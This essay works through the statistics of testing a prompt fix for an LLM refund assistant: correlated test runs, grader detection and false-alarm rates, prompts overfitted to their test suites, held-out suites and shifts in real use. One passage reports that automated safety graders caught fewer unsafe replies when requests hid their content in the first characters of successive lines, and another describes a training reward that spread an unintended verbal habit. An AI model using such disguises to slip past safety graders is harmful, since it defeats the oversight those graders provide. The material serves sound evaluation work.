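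For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen treated the most common label among the 20 replies to each request as the right one. A single reply matched it in 92.5% of cases, the majority of three replies in 95.1%, and the majority of ten in 97.8%. When Larsen instead compared single replies with the majority of five at the same temperature, they matched 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at the highest setting. These figures slightly overstate how well small samples do, because Larsen drew the samples from the same replies that set the majority.

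Matching the majority label is also the wrong goal for a patch. If a model refuses a request 17 times out of 20 and complies the other 3 times, the majority label is "refusal" and a single refusal counts as a match, even though the model still fails 15% of the time.

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark, sampling each prompt three times at temperature zero. In 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, none of the three replies failed. Broadwater then sampled each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, and 50 and 20 times at two higher temperatures. Many prompts that had looked safe now failed some of the time. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 samples. Models with similar scores on the three-sample test had failure rates that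 differed by up to a factor of two.

This is unsurprising, because three clean samples of one prompt rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 63% for that prompt.

Broadwater's conclusion that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk is true of the number of prompts that ever fail, which can only grow as samples accumulate. Shallow testing doesn't systematically underestimate the overall failure rate, because the expected share of failing replies is the same with 3 samples per prompt as with 100.

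The three-sample results also show that replies to the same prompt tended to pass or fail together, so the second and third replies added little information to the first. About 14.4% of the replies failed. If every prompt-model pair had had that same chance of failure, 63% of the pairs would have passed all three runs, but 82% did. In the pairs with at least one failure, about 79% of the replies failed.

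### The design effect

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one village, who tend to give similar answers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the standard correction to a 1965 work by Kish. The correction uses the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of total variance that comes from differences between groups. Here, each scenario is a group. If ρ is 0, rerunning a scenario is as informative as running a new one. If ρ is 1, every run of a scenario gives the same result, so repeats add no information.

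*Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) splits the variance of the measured failure rate into its two parts. With Q scenarios and m runs of each, it is

(σ_B² + σ_W²/m) / Q,

where σ_B² is the variance between scenarios and σ_W² the variance between runs of one scenario. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Written in terms of ρ, this is the variance for Q · m independent tests multiplied by

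1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which is the design effect. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

For 30 scenarios run ten times with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 tests carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. The upper bound from a clean run rises from 1% to about 5%. Other correlations give these results:

| Correlation between runs of one scenario | Effective number of tests | 95% upper bound after a clean run |
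|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 0.8 | 37 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The correlation, ρ, depends on how much the chance of failure varies between scenarios. If q is a scenario's chance of failure, ρ is the variance of q across scenarios divided by p(1 − p). Before the patch, the refund assistant failed in 0%, 4% or 28% of conversations, depending on the kind of conversation. Those rates give a ρ of 0.19, and any differences within each kind would raise it. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, 120 prompts with 20 answers each had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers held about as much information as 407 independent ones. Broadwater's three-sample figures are consistent with a correlation of about 0.8, though repeats at temperature zero should be unusually alike.

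The refund team can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because the results don't vary. It has to estimate ρ from the old prompt's failures or assume a cautious value.

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the exact formula for the bound is only a rule of thumb, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure probability drawn from a beta distribution. For the refund team, with a correlation of 0.5, that model gives a bound of 3.4%. This is lower than the rule of thumb's 5.3% because a beta distribution spreads the failures over more scenarios, so the suite is more likely to catch one. The bound would be 5.0% if about one scenario in ten failed half the time and the rest never failed. No other arrangement with this correlation gives a higher bound, so the rule of thumb is slightly cautious here.

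The same correction applies to tests that differ only superficially. Kaur points out that developers often build benchmarks from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. If the refund team had a language model write 25 variants of each of 12 scenarios, and results for variants of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.1, the 300 conversations would provide about as much information as 88 independent ones.

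### More scenarios or more runs

*Realized versus Population Reliability* proves that when the total number of runs is the only limit, the best plan is to run as many scenarios as possible, once each. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) gives the same advice for testing AI agents. The refund team would get the most from its 300 runs by using 300 separate scenarios.

Repeats can pay off if scenarios are expensive to write. When each new scenario costs c_s and each run costs c_r, the best number of runs per scenario is

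m* = √[(c_s / c_r) · (1 − ρ) / ρ].

Suppose a scenario costs a dollar to write and a cent to run, and ρ is 0.5. Then m* is 10, so running 30 scenarios ten times each is a good use of $33 and gives an effective sample size of 55. For the same money, the team could run only 32 scenarios once each, for an effective sample size of 32. But if a language model writes scenarios for a cent each, m* is 1 and the team should run each scenario only once.

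Larsen, by contrast, recommends at least three samples per prompt, and ten or more for deployment decisions. That advice suits a different question, how the model behaves on one particular prompt, which a developer has to answer when checking a repair. If an edit did nothing for disputes, a dispute conversation would still pass a single retest 72% of the time, but it would pass ten out of ten only 4% of the time. It makes sense to repeat the conversations that are known to fail and to run everything in the acceptance suite once.

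### Allowing for doubt about independence

A team that runs 300 separate scenarios still can't be sure that the results are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to include that doubt in the reliability calculation.

Their model, which Klotz published in 1973, has two unknowns. One is the failure probability p, and the other is λ, the chance that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. If λ equals p, the tests are independent. The chance that n tests in a row are clean is

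(1 − p) · [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]^(n−1).

When λ is 1, all the tests have the same result, and the expression reduces to 1 − p however large n is. A system that fails 1% of the time then has a 99% chance of passing any number of tests. Salako and Zhao describe how something like this could happen if the test cases are all easy or the oracle can't recognise the failures.

In that paper, the assessor needs a complete prior distribution for p. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop this requirement. For the refund patch, the calculation could go like this:

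1. Before testing, the team is 70% confident that p is at most 0.1%. It wants to know whether p is below 1%.
2. It gives a 5% chance to the results being positively correlated.
3. The calculation arranges these beliefs in the most damaging way. The 70% goes to a failure probability of exactly 0.1%. The 5% goes to an assistant just over the 1% limit whose results are perfectly correlated. The remaining 25% goes to an assistant just over the limit with independent results.

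After n clean tests, the team's confidence that p is below 1% is then

0.7 · 0.999^n / (0.7 · 0.999^n + 0.25 · 0.99^n + 0.05 · 0.99).

| Clean tests | Confidence if independence is certain | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97.2% | 89.4% |
| 400 | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 83.9% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 41.3% |

With the doubt included, confidence peaks just below 90% and then falls as more tests pass. An assistant that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row, whereas the perfectly correlated one has a 99% chance, so a longer clean run is stronger evidence that the tests could not have failed.

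When the claim is demanding, even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken what they establish. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests run without a failure. If the tests are certain to be independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.0047%. A 0.35% prior probability that the tests are positively correlated raises the bound to 10%, roughly 2,000 times as high. Allowing for negative correlation, in which a failure makes the next test more likely to pass, barely changes the bound when no test has failed.

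Confidence falls partly because the worst case sets a good assistant's failure rate at exactly 0.1%. If the team were instead 70% confident that the fault had gone completely, a clean run of any length would never lower its confidence, because an assistant without the fault would pass every test. But confidence would level off at 93.4%, because clean tests can't rule out that they would have been clean anyway.

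Only other evidence can remove that doubt. Salako and Zhao find that a few failures can help, because perfectly correlated tests would all pass or all fail. The refund team can get some of the same reassurance by running the old prompt through the same scenarios with the same grader. About six failures in 300 would show that the suite can record failures.

The Klotz model links each test only to the one before it, with a constant strength. The design effect better describes ten runs of one scenario, which are all linked to one another. Salako and Zhao's method is more useful for checking how much a conclusion depends on assuming that tests are independent than for describing a real test suite.

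### What a missed failure does to the bound

If the grader catches only 80% of wrong deadlines, a clean run limits only the rate of wrong deadlines that the grader would catch. To get a bound on all wrong deadlines, the team has to divide by 0.8, which turns 1% into about 1.25%. If the grader catches 50%, the bound becomes 2%. This correction is small compared with the one for repeated scenarios, but it assumes the team knows the detection rate.

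False alarms have a different effect. If d is the detection rate and f is the share of acceptable conversations that the grader marks as failures, the recorded failure rate is

d · p + f · (1 − p).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both give this formula in terms of correct answers. When failures are rare, the second term, which counts false alarms, makes up most of the recorded rate. Suppose the patched assistant fails in 0.1% of conversations, and the grader detects 80% of failures but also flags 1% of conversations that have none. The recorded failure rate is then 1.08%, and 93% of the recorded failures are false. With this grader, even a perfect assistant would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 conversations without a recorded failure.

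A grader's overall accuracy is a poor guide to either error. If the assistant fails 2% of the time, a grader that passes everything is right 98% of the time, but it will produce a clean run however often the assistant fails.

### How accurate model graders are

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports a human check of a grader built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The grader judged the safety of 855 replies by assistants that had a memory of earlier tasks, and of 855 replies to the same requests without one:

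| Replies checked | Unsafe replies caught | Acceptable replies marked unsafe | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 79 of 83 (95%) | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 69% |
| With memory | 175 of 177 (99%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) | 61% |

This grader misses very little, which suits a clean-run test, but at these false-alarm rates it would flag about 14 to 50 acceptable conversations in a run of 300.

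Other graders miss more. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven automated safety graders on Chinese questions and answers from a collection of 37,660 records. No grader had both the best detection and the fewest false alarms on disguised requests. All seven caught fewer unsafe replies when the request hid its content in the first characters of successive lines. The reference labels came mostly from other language models, and experts checked a sample, so the exact scores are less certain than they would be with a full human audit.

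Two graders can also agree on most replies but disagree about which ones are failures. Larsen had two models label the same 35,005 replies, and their labels matched on 89.1% of them, mostly plain refusals. Of the 3,453 replies that at least one model labeled compliance, both labeled only 1,417 (41%) that way.

Graders are not entirely consistent either. At temperature zero, one of Larsen's models gave the same reply on all five runs for 154 requests, but the grader labeled the identical replies inconsistently for 9 of them. So some of the apparent variation between runs came from the grading.

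Asking one grader to judge the same item several times adds less information than the number of ratings suggests. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge each item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between the ten ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so together they held only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. As with majority voting, repetition removes only occasional mistakes.

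These measurements mostly concern safety, where people also disagree about borderline cases. A grader may be much more accurate on a narrower question, such as whether a reply states the right refund deadline, but the team has to check its accuracy.

### Correcting the estimate with human checks

Solving the formula for p gives a corrected estimate:

p = (recorded rate − f) / (d − f).

If the grader flags 60 of 3,000 conversations, the recorded failure rate is 2%. If it detects 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, the corrected failure probability is 1.27%.

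People have to measure d and f on a sample, so sampling error affects the correction. Suppose they read 500 acceptable conversations, of which the grader flagged five. The false-alarm rate is 1%, but its 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. The corrected failure probability is 2.1% at the lower end of that interval and negative at the upper end. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), more automated grading can't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the human sample. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommend items missing from a catalogue. One of its false-alarm or detection estimates rested on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative.

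When failures are rare, having people read every flagged conversation is an easier way to deal with false alarms. In the example, they would read 60 conversations and find about 30 real failures. That leaves only the missed failures to estimate.

Reading a random sample of the passed conversations is an inefficient way to find errors the grader missed. About 8 of the 2,940 passed conversations contain a wrong deadline, so someone who read 300 would expect to find fewer than one. It is better to give the grader replies already known to be wrong, either taken from the old prompt's failures or written for the purpose. If the grader catches 48 of 60, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% lower bound of about 70%. Dividing the 1% bound from a clean run by 70% raises it to 1.4%. Since either bound could be wrong, the combined confidence is at least 90%, rather than 95%.

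The known failures also have to resemble the ones the grader will have to detect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders validated on one model's replies were less accurate on other models' replies and on replies to adversarial prompts. In the memory study, the same grader's false-alarm rate was almost four times as high in one condition as in the other.

A successful patch can cause this kind of shift. For example, the new instruction might eliminate the blatant errors, such as a deadline of 14 days, while the assistant still sometimes counts the 30 days from delivery. If the grader caught nearly all the blatant errors but few of the subtle ones, a detection rate measured on the old prompt's failures would be too high for the remaining failures.

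## Prompts tuned on the tests that judge them

Under the test-first recipe, the developer keeps editing the prompt until it passes the suite or the developer gives up. A clean run is therefore weaker evidence that the prompt works than it would be if the developer had written the prompt before running the suite.

A prompt can become tuned to its tests even if nobody copies test cases into it. A draft can pass because it rarely fails or because the suite lacks the conversations on which it fails, and a developer who keeps whichever draft passes selects for both. Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of the refund instruction, each of which leaves a wrong deadline in exactly 1% of conversations, and runs them all on the same 300 tests. Each version has a 4.9% chance of passing every test. If the versions fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The developer would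 then release that version and wrongly report, at 95% confidence, that its failure probability is below 1%.

### Drafts written in advance

If the developer writes all k drafts before running any tests, the correction takes three steps:

1. A draft with failure probability p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n.
2. The chance that at least one of k such drafts passes is at most k · (1 − p)^n, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. This is true even if the drafts tend to fail on the same conversations.
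3. Setting k · (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives

upper bound ≈ ln(k/0.05) / n.

With one draft this is the rule of three. With 20 drafts and 300 tests, it is ln(400)/300, or 2%.

| Drafts tried | 95% upper bound from 300 clean tests | Clean tests needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 459 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 597 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 757 |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 986 |

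The bound grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of k, but the team has to count every draft it ran toward k, including the ones it threw away.

### Drafts written in response to results

Most developers write each new draft to fix the test failures of the previous one. The 20th draft therefore depends on the test results, and different results would have led to a different draft. The sum in step 2 has to cover every draft the developer might have written, which can be far more than 20.

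In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove a general rule for choices made after seeing test feedback. Suppose a conclusion would be wrong with probability at most β for any choice fixed in advance. If the feedback before the choice could have taken N forms, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most N · β. Each yes-or-no answer doubles N, so k such answers multiply the risk by up to 2^k.

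The size of the correction therefore depends on how much the developer sees. These are the results for 20 drafts and 300 tests, if the developer stops at the first clean run:

| What the developer learns about each failed draft | Drafts that might have been written | 95% upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it failed | 20 | 2.0% |
| Whether it did better than the old prompt | about 1 million | 5.5% |
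| How many tests it failed | about 10^47 | 31% |
| Which tests it failed | over 10^1,700 | over 99.9% |

The first row is no worse than the correction for drafts written in advance, because a developer who hears only the same "failed" each time could have written all 20 drafts beforehand. The other rows allow for the worst possible use of the feedback, so they limit what the team can claim rather than estimate how bad the prompt is.

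Dwork and colleagues also ran a simulation in which reusing the tests made a useless predictor look accurate. They generated 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label for each case, so no method could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst had 10,000 cases for tuning and another 10,000 as a holdout. Before testing the predictor, the analyst used the holdout only to check, one variable at a time, whether each variable correlated with the label in the same direction as in the tuning set. The analyst combined 500 of the variables that passed this check into a predictor, which was over 63% accurate on the holdout.

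Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns about the holdout. If the scores on the tuning data and the holdout are close, it reports the tuning score. Otherwise it reports the holdout score with random noise added. After a set number of disagreements, it stops reporting scores. In the simulation this prevented the overfitting, but the reported accuracy could be off by about four points, which is far too imprecise for a claim about 1%.

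*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies a similar idea to machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a leaderboard. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Only a limited number of results can clear the margin, so the feedback can take relatively few forms. After k submissions scored on n tests, the guaranteed error is on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard can be wrong by about √(k/n), which is much worse when k is large. With 20 drafts and 300 tests, both formulas give errors of more than 20 percentage points.

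An entrant can produce the larger error on purpose by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score better than chance, and submitting their majority vote. Real entrants seem to do little of this. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a competition on photo quality and found that public and private scores differed by no more than chance would produce. They suggest that people who use the holdout only to check whether a new version clearly beats the last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule. A developer who reads the failed conversations and writes an instruction for each one is not following that rule.

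### Whether prompts are too short to overfit

One reply is that prompts are short, so they can hold little information about the peculiarities of a test suite. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length. If the sum in step 2 covers all of them, the result holds however the developer used the tests, and there is no need to count drafts.

There are V^L possible prompts of L tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of V, and the bound after n clean tests is about (L · ln V + 3)/n. Suppose the refund instruction has 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A 1% bound takes about 33,000 clean tests, and 300 clean tests give an exact bound of 66%. If the rest of the system prompt was already fixed, only the new instruction counts towards L.

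Most of those strings are gibberish that no developer would write. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gets tighter bounds by giving more of the allowed risk to prompts that are more probable under a language model. This replaces L · ln V with −ln P, where P is the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt. If it assigns each of the 30 tokens a probability of 5%, the 1% bound takes about 9,200 clean tests, and 300 clean tests give a bound of 27%. The bound holds only if the language model's probabilities do not depend on the test conversations.

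Akinwande and colleagues tested their bounds on image classifiers built with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. A search program built a short text prompt for each category, trying every token in the vocabulary at each step and keeping the one that gave the fewest errors on the tuning images.

| Image collection | Error on tuning images | Error on new images | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
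| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | 14.2% | 18.0% | 26.6% |
| OfficeHome, household and office objects | 7.0% | 11.5% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10, only 20 tuning images per category | 2.0% | 13.8% | 63.4% |

The first row supports the reply. So does another experiment, in which the researchers gave some of the tuning images random labels and the search could not find prompts that fitted the wrong labels. But the full CIFAR-10 collection has 50,000 tuning images. The search in the last row used 200, which is closer to the size of the refund suite, and the error on new images was seven times the error on the tuning images. A developer would search much less thoroughly, so the gap between error on the tests and error on new cases should be smaller.

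The number of tests is decisive in theory too. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that results carry over to new cases when the tests far outnumber the tokens in the prompt, but may not when the prompt is long relative to the test suite. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that with few examples, the number of possible prompts can make such guarantees vacuous.

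### Measured gaps between tuning and held-out results

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, measured the gap for two system prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations. An automatic optimiser read the agent's failures on 24 training tasks, rewrote the prompts, and used 24 validation tasks to choose among the versions. Lumer and colleagues then scored the winner on 500 held-out tasks. The three sets had no topics in common. Scores ran from 0 to 1:

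| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The prompts really did improve, but on average by half as much as the validation scores suggested.

Copying from the training questions probably doesn't explain the gap. Nearly half of the winning prompt in the first run was a list of those questions with their answers, but the prompt gained only 0.090 on them, about the same as on the held-out tasks. The list is also unlikely to have raised the validation score, because the validation tasks were on other topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing the best of several versions on a small sample with a noisy grader. Scores varied so much between tasks that an average over 24 of them has a standard error of about 0.06.

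Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found a smaller gap across 17 edited prompts for tasks such as legal classification and mathematics. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 points on held-out ones. In three cases it rose on validation and fell on the held-out test, by one question each time. In a separate check, accuracy reached 95.3% when they gave the optimiser the test questions as feedback and 73.4% when they withheld them. A developer who edits a prompt while reading the failed tests is closer to the position of the optimiser that received the test questions.

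Other measurements show that small suites are a poor basis for choosing between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of graders for clinical notes, gains of five to seven points on 20 consultations did not appear on 47 others. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.20 between the scores used to select prompts and their scores on new questions, though the selected prompt still beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), where models rewrote the software around an agent, the final version scored below the best validation score in 115 of 162 runs.

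Results on the tests used for tuning are sometimes close to results on new ones. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) reports that results changed little when prompts refined on 150 clinical notes were run on a sealed set of 150 more, or on samples of 1,000 and 5,000. But that study measured how well different prompts agreed, not how often they were right. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that tuning ordinary classifiers directly on the test set inflated their accuracy by only about 0.1 to 1.6 points.

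But whether a gap is mild depends on the claim. One percentage point hardly matters when a model is right 80% of the time, but for the refund patch it is the difference between a failure probability of 0.5%, which meets the 1% limit, and 1.5%, which does not.

### Tests the developer has not seen

A team can avoid these corrections by holding out part of its test suite. The developer tunes the prompt on one half, settles the wording, and only then runs the other half, once. If each half has 299 conversations, a held-out run with no failures gives the full 1% bound. The total of 598 conversations is almost exactly what the correction for 20 drafts written in advance would require, and the held-out result is valid no matter how the developer used the first half.

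Related test items have to go in the same half. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* recommends splitting by consultation, because test items from one consultation share a transcript. Likewise, the refund team should keep all variants of a scenario together. The same study measured the old prompts on the held-out set before the search began, and kept a new prompt only if it beat the old one there. One prompt gained 5.2 points on the acceptance set, with 8 wins and 3 losses, but showed no improvement worth releasing on the held-out set.

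If the sealed run contains a failure and the developer reads it, the team needs fresh conversations for the next attempt. Five attempts take up to about 2,500 conversations under the earlier rule of dividing the 5% risk among attempts. Alternatively, someone else can keep the suite and tell the developer only whether the prompt passed. Then 459 hidden conversations are enough for all five attempts (first row of the feedback table), but the developer doesn't learn what went wrong and has to look for the fault elsewhere.

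Liang's rule that every production failure becomes a permanent test conflicts with keeping tests sealed. Such tests are good for catching old faults, but developers have seen them when they write later prompts, so passing them is weak evidence about new conversations. Sealed tests also have to resemble real use. *TextReg* (2026) describes tuned prompts that pick up narrow instructions, and warns that they may keep working on held-out cases from the same source while doing worse on related tasks.

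Automated repair tools can build the separation in. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SYNAPSE*, repair "skills", which are documents of instructions that an agent reads before a task. One skill told the agent to leave out units when reading values from scanned documents, so it dropped the word "crores" from a sum of money and made it ten million times too small. For scanned documents, the procedure was:

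1. The agent answers 107 repair questions, and a second model proposes edits to the instructions that seem responsible for the failures.
2. The program discards any edit that fixes none of the failures that prompted it, and sends at most four of the rest to validation.
3. It accepts the best edit only if the edited skill passes more of 53 separate validation questions than the current skill does.
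4. After three rounds, the researchers run the final skill on 374 held-out questions.

In two recorded runs, only 19 of 37 edits fixed any of the failures that had prompted them. The final skills still improved held-out accuracy by 4.3 to 14.7 points, depending on the model. The gains were 4.8 to 9.6 points on mathematical questions, of which 35 were used for repair, 17 for validation and 125 for the held-out test.

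The validation scores were still a poor guide to small differences between skills. A simplified version of the tool produced a skill that passed 51 of 53 validation questions, one more than the full version's skill, but answered ten fewer of the 374 held-out questions correctly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, with suites this small, an edit can be accepted by chance. They also recorded test scores for earlier versions of their method during development, so the held-out questions were not completely hidden from the tool's designers.

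Testing a fix for a rare fault requires a much larger validation suite. If the old refund prompt fails in 2% of conversations, it has a 34% chance of passing all 53 validation tests. In that case, no edit could pass more tests, so the tool would reject even a perfect patch.

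## When real use differs from the tests

A sealed test suite protects against tuning, but its conversations may differ from those customers will have. The model may also behave differently in tests than with customers. In either case, the bound from a clean run is correct for the tests but may be far too low for real use.

### One prompt, two companies

In the formula p = Σ P(x) · q(x), a patch can lower q(x), the chance of a failure in conversations of kind x, but their share P(x) depends on the customers. Suppose the refund patch has cut the chance of a wrong deadline to 0.1% when a customer asks outright, and to 4% when the deadline comes up midway through a dispute. The two companies from the original example, one with calmer customers than the other, then get different results from the same prompt:

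| Kind of billing conversation | Chance of a wrong deadline | Share at first company | Contribution | Share at second company | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds never come up | 0% | 80% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Asked outright | 0.1% | 15% | 0.015% | 25% | 0.025% |
| Midway through a dispute | 4% | 5% | 0.200% | 25% | 1.000% |
| Total | | | 0.215% | | 1.025% |

The patch meets a 1% limit on failures at the first company but slightly exceeds it at the second. The second company could easily overlook this if it relied on the first company's tests, because 300 conversations drawn from the first company's customers would contain no failures 52% of the time.

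How far off the bound can be depends on how much the shares differ. If S(x) is the share of kind x in the test suite, then

P(x) · q(x) = [P(x) / S(x)] · S(x) · q(x).

So p is at most R times the failure probability under the suite's mix, where R is the largest value of P(x)/S(x). Disputes make up 25% of the second company's conversations but only 5% of the first company's, so R is 5. A clean run on the first company's conversations therefore rules out only failure probabilities above about 5% for the second company. The worst case is an assistant that fails only in disputes.

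The ratio doesn't account for kinds of conversation that the suite leaves out. If 1% of real conversations are of a kind nobody tested, the assistant could fail in all of them, which raises the bound from 1% to 2%.

Tests need to match the wording of real requests as well as the share of each kind. Zhao points out that customers phrase the same request in many ways, and a model may answer some phrasings correctly and others wrongly. In research that Zhao cites, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small older model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A developer who writes test disputes in tidy, complete sentences may therefore measure the wrong q(x) for disputes.

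Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, did the reading-comprehension calculation mentioned earlier. Their method, HIP-LLM, estimates reliability for each kind of task and combines the estimates using assumed shares of use. GPT-4o's two scores, 90.9% and 55.2%, came from yes/no questions (a set called BoolQ) and high-school multiple-choice questions (RACE-H). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The researchers tried three shares for RACE-H, with BoolQ making up the rest. Weighting the scores accordingly gives these failure rates:

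| Assumed share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

GPT-4o's failure rate more than triples between the first row and the last, while Sonnet's rises by less than 50%. On these scores, GPT-4o would be more reliable than Sonnet only if RACE-H questions made up less than 3% of use.

GPT-4o's 55.2% looks doubtful, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same questions and the paper elsewhere describes GPT-4o as better on them. None of the weights were measured. The middle one comes from the number of questions in each set, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn against using such a stand-in for a real deployment. They also assume that every task starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones, so their method doesn't cover a customer who returns to a long conversation.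 The example is best read as arithmetic showing that the more unevenly a model performs, the more its reliability depends on the mix of questions.

### Goblins in 2.5% of responses

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that appeared mostly in one small part of ChatGPT's use. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company investigated the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

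The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, each with its own system prompt, and a second analysis found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in one called "Nerdy", whose prompt called for an enthusiastic mentor who used language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

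The personality's prompt explained only part of this. During training, OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of these creatures increased under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Training can spread a habit this way, especially when developers reuse a model's own answers as training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5.

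OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the habit. The company gives no figures on how well the instruction worked.

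Retiring the personality reduced the number of goblins by changing P(x), since GPT-5.4 itself stayed the same. GPT-5.5 then raised q(x) for everyone else.

Suppose a team draws 300 responses at random from a service where one group of users receives 2.5% of them. About 8 will come from that group. If none of the 8 contains a failure, the 95% upper bound on the group's failure probability is

1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 31%.

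The overall bound of 1% is still correct, because a group that fails 31% of the time adds only 0.8 percentage points to the total. But people in that group could see almost one response in three fail. Lowering the group's own bound to 1% takes 299 of its responses, and a random sample would need about 12,000 responses to include that many. A team that knows about the group can draw the 299 directly from it, but OpenAI didn't know which group to look at until its second investigation.

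### How much users' prompts change

The shares also change over time and differ between sets of users. In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures this shift in WildChat, a collection of about a million messages that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access.

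The researchers kept the opening messages that were in English and divided them by date, place and user group, with the groups based on how early people had started using the service and how heavily they used it. This gave 192 pairs, each with one set of prompts for training and a different set for evaluation. For each pair, they compared two versions of a small model with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One was trained on prompts and replies from the training set, and the other on prompts like those in the evaluation set. GPT-4o judged which version gave better answers to 100 evaluation prompts.

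The MAUVE score measures how alike two sets of prompts are, and it is close to 1 for sets with the same mix. Two random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on average.

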